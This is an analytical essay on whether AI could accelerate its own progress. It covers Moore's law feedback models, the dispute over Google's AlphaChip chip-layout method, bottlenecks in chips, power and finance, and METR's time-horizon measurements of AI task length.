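Hanson, an economist, raised two objections. The first was that computer power is not the same as smartness. Chess gives him some support. A post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) shows that the best chess programs gained rating points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while their computing power grew exponentially. But the series only requires the AIs to work faster, not to become smarter, and a researcher of fixed ability who thinks twice as fast does two years' thinking in one.

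Hanson also asked for a more detailed argument that computing power would keep doubling every two subjective years. The rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues later measured is a reason to doubt that it would, because the same group of researchers would need longer for each new doubling. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, a period of about 21 doublings, so each doubling took on average about 14% more effort than the one before.

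A 14% rise in difficulty is small compared with a doubling of the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes 2 × 1.14/2, or 1.14 years. Each later doubling takes about 57% as long as the one before, so the total time is still finite, about 4.7 years instead of 4. Intel's 347-fold rise increases the total only to 5.8 years. For the total to be infinite, research effort would have had to double with every doubling of density, a rise of about three-million-fold since 1971. It did not rise that much; Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with pointing out that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

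If denser chips now provide more parallel computation rather than faster thinking, each doubling would give the laboratory twice as many AI researchers working at the old speed, and some of them would duplicate each other's work. Each doubling would still take less time than the last, but the time would shrink more gradually. If λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is 0.5, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and all the doublings together take a little over eight years.

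The calculation also bears on a conversation Yudkowsky describes having with Kurzweil, whose chart extended the same exponential past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the trend wouldn't steepen once such machines were doing the research. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that progress might get harder as fast as the machines got better at solving problems. That would require the added difficulty per doubling to jump from its historical 14% to about 100% just as AIs took over the research. This could happen if chips reached a physical limit at that moment, but the record up to 2014 shows no sign of it.

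### Factories and physical tests

So rising difficulty alone does not refute Yudkowsky's series. Its weak premise is that everything research depends on speeds up along with the chips. Yudkowsky stated this premise in 2008, when he imagined researchers whose minds run as software. He had to suppose that the customers and investors also ran on the same chips, and that robots and sensors kept pace. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to show how a strong feedback loop changes the shape of a curve.

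Making a chip involves depositing and etching layers of material, and a faster computer does not speed up the chemistry. Someone also has to build the factory. Suppose that six months of the original two years is physical work that the AIs cannot accelerate, that the number of factories and laboratories stays fixed, and that both the physical work and the thinking grow by 14% with each doubling. The table compares this case with the two versions of the series in which everything speeds up. The six months is an invented figure, because Bloom and colleagues did not measure the share of physical work in chip research.

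| Doubling | Everything speeds up, constant difficulty | Everything speeds up, 14% harder each time | Physical work does not speed up, 14% harder each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1.14 years | 1.43 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 0.65 years | 1.14 years |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 11 weeks | 1.02 years |
| 8th | 6 days | 2 weeks | 1.3 years |
| 12th | 9 hours | 1.6 days | 2.2 years |

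With the physical work included, the doubling time falls to about a year by the fifth doubling. It then rises again, because the AIs' thinking by then takes almost no time and the tests keep getting longer, so computing power does not become infinite. The first ten doublings take about 13 years, compared with 20 at the historical pace. This would still be a big gain without any growth in research staff or laboratories, and it agrees with Yudkowsky's more modest claim that research "ought to go substantially faster" if researchers ran on their own chips.

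The result would change if AIs could also speed up the physical work, for example by designing better instruments or replacing tests with simulations. The former Intel engineer's account suggests that simulations already replace some of the work. Companies could also build more laboratories and run more tests at once, although that takes money and construction time from outside the loop. The history of human engineers provides little evidence on how much of the physical work AI can remove or speed up.

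### From chips to AI

Moore's law shows that exponential growth with a feedback loop need not lead to runaway growth. Chips had both for more than four decades, but their growth rate stayed about constant, and even that required an 18-fold increase in research effort.

The history of Moore's law is much weaker evidence that AI cannot accelerate its own progress. Computers helped chip engineers, but people still did the research, and AI might do the research itself. In Jones's equation, this would raise the elasticity for chips from 0.8 to 1.8 if λ is 1, well above the threshold. The industry's past growth is therefore little evidence, in either direction, of what would happen after such a change.

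Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that AI software may also avoid the worst of the physical delays. In chess, for example, better software more than made up for a slower machine. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and according to Yudkowsky's figures a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

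However, the 14% figure may not apply to AI software. Bloom and colleagues estimated how much harder research gets with each doubling in various technologies and industries, and chips had nearly the smallest increase. Their estimates imply that each doubling is about eleven times as hard as the last for productivity in the American economy as a whole, and at least twenty times as hard for corn yields. If AI research were like either of these, doubling the researchers' speed each time would not be nearly enough, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Data on AI are needed to tell whether AI research is more like chips or corn.

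Computing hardware no longer improves as Kurzweil expected. In 2001 he thought that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year, and that the doubling time would keep shortening. *Eroom's law strikes again* describes a slowdown in the growth of computing power and attributes much of it to the falling productivity of chip research. When each new generation of chips adds less computing power per dollar, AI developers have to buy more chips to keep their computing power growing at the old rate.

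## Chips designed with the help of AI

Engineers now use machine learning to lay out some of the chips that train AI models. Better chips allow larger models, and better models may help to design the next chips. The chip industry has had a similar loop for decades, but its design software did not learn from experience. AI can also add computing power without improving any chip, because companies use AI revenue to buy more chips.

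### From architecture to data centre

Engineers first choose a chip's architecture, including which processing units it has, how much memory they share and how data travel between them. They then describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code. Software turns this code into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them.

In the layout stage, engineers decide where the components go. They usually start with the macros, which are large components, mostly memory arrays. Standard cells, which are small logic gates, fill the space between them. Software then adds the power supply, clock signal and wires. Throughout the process, verification engineers check that the circuit does what its designers intended. The finished design goes to a factory, a step known as tapeout. After manufacturing, the chips are packaged, tested and installed in a data centre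 with enough power and cooling.

Chip engineers sometimes have to return to an earlier design stage. According to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), an engineer may wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate one layout. If the result is poor, the engineer tries another layout or asks the RTL team to change the circuit.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the design time for a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months and the average cost for the 3-nanometre manufacturing process at $600–650 million, of which labour makes up 50–70%. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which wants to speed up chip design, so it has a reason to stress the delay. But Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described the same problem in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They wrote that chips took years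 to design, which forced engineers to guess what AI models would need two to five years later.

Chip designers use AI to some degree at every stage. Language models write RTL code and verification tests, and Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve has proposed a change to a circuit in one of the company's AI chips. Layout has the longest public record, so it is the best stage for checking how much AI contributes.

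### Layout as a game

Google's method, which the company later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Here, each action places a macro on a grid. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clusters of components can be placed on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 positions in the board game Go.

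AlphaChip places the macros one at a time. Another program then places clusters of standard cells by treating the wires as springs that pull connected components together. Only after this does AlphaChip receive its reward:

reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected components and adding the rectangle's width and height. For example, if three connected components sit at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

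This reward is a stand-in for what engineers want, a fast, small chip that uses little power. Measuring those properties takes hours, but according to the 2020 paper, reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples, so the program needs a score it can compute in milliseconds. How good AlphaChip's designs can be is therefore limited by how well the quick score predicts the speed, size and power use of the finished chip.

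Google divides a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then gave it up to six more hours on each new block. They compared its layouts with human engineers' layouts on five blocks from a tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three blocks and slightly more on the other two. Across all five, they used about 4% less power and 3% less wire. The worst timing violation, the amount by which the slowest signal misses its deadline, was smaller on every block.

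The reported time saving was much larger, with AlphaChip taking under six hours and people taking months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because AlphaChip's six hours cover only the placement of macros and leave out 48 hours of earlier training, while the months include repeated rounds with commercial software. Including the training, 54 hours is still far less than a month, but the published figures don't show how much sooner a whole chip was finished.

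Mirhoseini and colleagues also expected the method to save thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation. That may be a small share of the total. If a design needs $300 million of labour at $200 an hour, engineers spend 1.5 million hours on it, and saving 10,000 hours reduces the work by less than 1%. The proportional saving in calendar time could be larger if the rest of the team has to wait for the layout.

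Google has used AlphaChip in production. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

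### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first challenge came from a second team at Google, which compared the method with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with some layout and repeatedly moves or swaps components at random. It keeps the improvements and, especially early on, some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The team reported that a well-built version usually found better layouts than reinforcement learning, in less time. Google refused to approve the team's paper for publication. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee at Google found that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions.

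In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego then tried to reproduce the results. Google had released much of its code but not the TPU blocks, and it had released some parts only as programs that outsiders could run but not read. The group therefore rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence, a maker of chip design software, both beat Google's method.

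Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, combined the two sets of results in a broader critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that the reward ignores signal timing, so any improvement in timing on Google's five blocks could be luck. He also thought that placing macros one by one on a coarse grid was a handicap, since other methods can move many components at once to any position. He suggested that Google might be using its own tool on TPUs out of habit, for blocks that don't limit the chip's speed.

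Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run their method as published. The group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, which is the source of AlphaChip's advantage. It had also gathered experience with 26 processes instead of 512, used half as many graphics processors (GPUs), and stopped some training runs too early. Its test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, whereas Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested more easily.

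They also described an unpublished blind test from May 2020, in which Google engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each had been made. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Licence terms prevented Google from publishing the comparison in detail. They responded to the suggestion that Google tolerated poor layouts by saying that TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and that winning the TPU team's trust had taken them a long time.

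A former Google employee also accused the researchers of fraud in a lawsuit over his dismissal, and Markov publicized the accusation further. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee had admitted he had no evidence of fraud. *Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, added a warning to it in September 2023 and investigated. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum, leaving the paper's claims in place.

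The best evidence on performance comes from *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which the San Diego group published in late 2025. The group tested a version of AlphaChip that Google had released already trained on 20 TPU blocks. They gave it 256 experience-gathering processes and twice the suggested amount of training, and added 7-nanometre designs. The table gives the results for Ariane, a small processor that is the only 7-nanometre test design Google has made public. Lower values are better throughout.

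| Method | Estimated wirelength | AlphaChip's own cost score | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, already trained | 0.94 m | 0.761 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.75 m | 0.946 | about 1 minute |
| Human expert | 0.93 m | 1.126 | not measured |

Simulated annealing used 14% less wire than AlphaChip and scored better on the measure that AlphaChip was trained to improve. It ran on a single server without GPUs. In nine further tests on three public designs, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring in seven, while AlphaChip had better total timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six tests.

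Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's cost score poorly predicted the finished chip's wirelength and timing. Among 30 good layouts of Ariane, the rank correlation between the score and the final wirelength was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with each of the two timing measures was below 0.1. This supports Markov's objection to the reward.

Some criticisms of AlphaChip held up less well. The earlier San Diego study had found that starting positions supplied by commercial software improved the wirelength of Google's method by up to 10%, a result Markov emphasized. The effect disappeared in the new tests. Training on other blocks also helped AlphaChip with one large design, on which it learned nothing useful when trained from scratch.

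On public designs, the older methods do better. As of November 2025, the San Diego group knew of no one outside Google who had published a reproduction of its claims. No outsider can run the same comparison on TPU blocks, because Google keeps them secret. Communications of the ACM asked the company for benchmark results and did not get them. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Cheng and Kahng helped develop one of the methods that Google said it had beaten, and Markov co-wrote the rejected Google paper and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

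Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in production chips shows that its engineers found them good enough, but not that simulated annealing or a newer commercial tool would have done worse. The size of AI's contribution depends on that comparison. If the critics are right, Google could have had chips at least as good without machine learning. If Google is right, the published gains are a few per cent in power and wiring, plus an unknown amount of time saved.

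### Chip design in 2026

Researchers have not settled on reinforcement learning as the way to lay out chips. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) treats the question in its title as open, and criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn. It prefers methods that use experts' layouts to infer what makes a layout good. These might produce a better reward than a fixed formula, but they rely on human work.

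Much of the recent work uses language models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has adapted a language model, ChipNeMo, to chip design, and its researchers have built VerilogCoder, a set of agents that write circuit descriptions. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) surveys these and other systems, including Saarthi, an agent for formal verification (proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification). In February 2026 Cadence announced an agent for chip design and verification, and Siemens released a set of agents for the same work.

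Benchmarks would be more informative than product launches, which don't show how many months a tool saves. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists several new benchmarks, including HWE-Bench, which tests whether agents can repair real hardware bugs. Bug repair suits AI because a simulator can check each attempt. But passing tests does not prove that a circuit is correct, and mistakes cost more in hardware than in software because a company may have to manufacture the chip again instead of fixing the fault with an update.

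Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after leaving Google, has the most ambitious plan. Lightspeed's *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (2026) describes a platform that would cover the whole design process, so that developers could design AI models and chips together. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports that the company wants to shorten design from years to weeks and had raised $335 million by January 2026 with fewer than ten employees. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the company, reports a valuation of $4 billion and lists Nvidia's venture capital arm among the investors.

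The valuation reflects what investors hope for, and designing a chip in weeks instead of years would go far beyond what AlphaChip has shown. AlphaChip shortened one step, but designing a chip in weeks would also require AI to handle the architecture, circuit code and verification, with few errors for people to find and correct.

### How much a faster design stage would help

Suppose a new chip generation takes 36 months, half for design and half for manufacturing, testing and installation. If AI makes design ten times faster, design shrinks from 18 months to 1.8, but the other stages still take 18. The full cycle falls to 19.8 months, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Bottlenecks limit research as a whole in the same way. The table extends this example. Its last column assumes that every generation doubles performance and that work on each one starts when the previous one is finished.

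| What AI changes | Length of cycle | Speed-up | Growth in performance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 1 | 26% |
| Removes three months of layout work | 33 months | 1.1 | 29% |
| Makes all design ten times faster | 19.8 months | 1.8 | 52% |
| Makes all design instant | 18 months | 2 | 59% |
| Makes design ten times faster and everything else twice as fast | 10.8 months | 3.3 | 116% |

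Once design takes almost no time, even much better AI barely shortens the cycle. Growth rises from 26% to at most 59% a year and then stays there. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would also have to speed up the factories and construction sites, or make each generation a bigger improvement than the last.

Companies start developing one generation of chips before they finish the last. Google's tapeouts for the v5e, v5p and Trillium came in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, about 13 months apart, though each chip took longer than that to develop. Because generations overlap, a shorter design stage doesn't necessarily lead to more frequent chips, but it does let engineers start later and design for more recent AI models. A chip can still be the latest available long after its design is finished. Google DeepMind called Trillium the latest TPU in September 2024, almost two years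 after its tapeout.

Faster design could also lead to better chips. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that comparing many architectures used to be impractical because evaluating each one properly took months. If AI can produce a good layout in hours, engineers can test many architectures and keep the best. This could be worth more than the time saved on any single layout. However, engineers might choose the wrong architecture if the score used to judge layouts poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip.

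Google already designs its chips and models together. Its *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes a continuous loop in which AI researchers influence the hardware and the hardware speeds up their research. People who know what the next model needs still pass much of the information between research and hardware design.

### More chips

Total computing power depends on the number of chips as well as their quality. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. By that estimate, quarterly capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation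 of chips.

These figures include growth from both better chips and more chips. If the average chip improved by 40% a year, for example, companies would have to buy about 1.8 times as many each year to reach 2.5-fold growth. After three years they would be buying almost six times as many. A design tool contributes only to the 40% improvement in each chip. At the current pace, total computing power grows as much in 16 days as it would from AlphaChip's 4% power saving, even if that saving applied to the whole chip and companies could turn all of it into extra computing.

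AI also increases the number of chips through the economic loop, in which developers spend their models' revenue on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within individual companies. It would work even if AI never designed a chip or improved an algorithm, as long as customers paid for better models.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of this loop is again a product of elasticities. Suppose 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.25%, and each 1% of capability raises revenue by 1.6%. Then 1% more compute brings in 0.4% more revenue, which pays for only 0.4% more chips. With a strength of 0.4, this loop would fade without help from other loops. But if the research loop adds 0.67, the value of R in the earlier example, the total is 1.07 and growth accelerates. These numbers are invented, and they leave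 out the extra data and research computing that revenue can also buy.

The calculation assumes that a developer can buy more chips without driving up their price. This is reasonable for one company, but not for the whole industry. When the factories are full, spending extra revenue on chips raises their price until somebody builds another factory, which takes years.

Finance is a second limit. Current AI revenue pays for only part of the expansion. Much of the rest comes from large technology companies' other businesses and from investors who expect AI to earn more later. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. The loop can therefore grow faster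 than revenue as long as investors expect it to pay off, but it can slow abruptly if they stop expecting that, even while the models are still improving.

Data centres also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips required over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City. The power supply has not stopped construction so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

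AI-assisted chip design would be most valuable if power became the main limit on computing. A company that could not get another gigawatt could still add computing power by replacing its chips with ones that do more work per watt, and a 4% saving in power would allow about 4% more computing.

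## The growing length of tasks that AI can complete

The most commonly cited exponential trend in AI itself is the length of the software tasks it can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first published this trend in March 2025. The *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say it helped inspire calls to slow AI development. Unlike Moore's count of components on a chip, METR's figure is a statistical estimate, so its meaning depends on how METR calculates it.

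### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a financial program run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors. A program scores every task, and METR turns each score into a pass or a fail.

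METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. When METR had no usable human times, its researchers estimated the length.

Each AI model attempts each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

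p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the probability of success is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance at two hours and a 20% chance at eight hours.

AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results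 on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still between six and seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

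METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
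| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The table's estimates for models up to Opus 4.5 date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth in the table. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 190-fold in 23 months, doubling about every three months.

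This was faster than METR's staff expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that in February. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold a year.

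### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The 228-task suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of these, few data remain near the 50% point, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, and why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

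METR could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Four human attempts at each of ten 160-hour tasks, each about a working month long, would take 6,400 hours. That is about two and a half times as long as all the human attempts in the original study. In the 228-task suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

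Task length is also harder to interpret for very long tasks. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. A month-long project usually has parts that colleagues can do at the same time, so its length depends on the size of the team as well as the difficulty of the work.

Automatic scoring creates another problem, because much research has no answer that a program can check. The November update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated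 Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them.

### Horizons at 80% success

Because a model that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, METR also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that these 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (Blockchain.News, 2026), which relays a post by Ethan Mollick, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

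The 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, so models reach a given task length at 80% reliability some time after they reach it at 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that after two doublings, or 14 months at the original pace, models will do at 80% reliability what they now do at 50%. With a fivefold gap between the horizons and a doubling time of 131 days, the delay would be about ten months.

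Even an 80% success rate may be too low for research that runs without supervision. If a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody catches the errors, the project succeeds only 11% of the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Disputes over the tasks and the curve

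METR (2026) reviewed its own methods and concluded that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and that a different sample could often halve or double a model's horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. The drop was almost entirely due to a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

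Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. METR writes clear instructions and chooses work that a program can score, whereas real projects often have vague goals and depend on knowledge that only insiders have. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, but were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

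People who already know a project also work faster than the people METR timed. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. For this reason, METR compares a model with a new hire or freelancer rather than with an employee who knows the project.

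Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam then estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. These estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons from the internal work.

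Some of this gap may come from how the tasks were timed. If OpenAI's 16 minutes is the time an experienced employee would need, a newcomer might take between 80 minutes and almost five hours, compared with nearly nine hours for the METR-based estimate. The internal figures could also be lower because some tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model must solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 1, the impossible tasks would cut the model's 80% horizon by 75% but its 50% horizon by only 30%.

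Neither explanation readily accounts for Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved. The data also cover only four months at one company. But if the difference persists, METR's trend overstates how fast AI is improving at the work that AI companies need done. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, though it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined.

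The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%, although METR found that most of these results still fell within the published confidence intervals.

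These errors affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated every horizon threefold, the trend would be three times too high but would double just as often. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. By contrast, a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

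The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length. METR considers this likely, because the longest estimates in noisy data are more often too high. But even if the measured horizon of Mythos Preview were twice its true length and that of GPT-4o were correct, the doubling time between them would rise only from 3.0 to 3.5 months. The growth is therefore real on this kind of software task, even though nobody knows the latest horizons precisely.

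### Exponential in hours, linear in points

Whether AI progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. Epoch AI uses statistics similar to METR's to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score based on many benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and each model gets a capability score, and a model does better on a benchmark the further its score is above the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI isn't tied to an outside measure, such as how long tasks take humans, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its points harder to interpret.

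The best ECI score has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year, apart from changes of pace, while the time horizon has multiplied. These descriptions of the same progress are compatible. If every ten points on the index corresponded to a fivefold longer horizon, a rise in the best score from 130 to 140 could lengthen the horizon from one hour to five, and a further rise to 150 would then lengthen it to 25 hours.

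In METR's formula, an AI's probability of completing a task depends on the difference between log h and log t, where h is the AI's time horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. The logarithm of the horizon therefore serves as a capability score, and it has risen at a roughly steady rate.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without such units, the data can't show whether capability itself is growing exponentially. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although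 both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 came from crossing the range between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises.

METR's trend also doesn't show how much a longer horizon helps research. If research output doubled every time the horizon did, it would grow exponentially too. But if each doubling of the horizon added only a tenth of the original output, ten doublings would make tasks about a thousand times longer while only doubling research output.

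### The inputs behind the trend

Among models built with similar methods, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points to the ECI. A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year will therefore see a steady rise in its models' ECI scores and an exponential rise in the length of tasks they can complete, even if AI does none of its research.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At 4.5 times per year, compute doubles every five and a half months and grows more than 1,800-fold in five years.

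Better algorithms added to this growth. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year. If compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's researchers later used the ECI to estimate algorithmic efficiency and got figures that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

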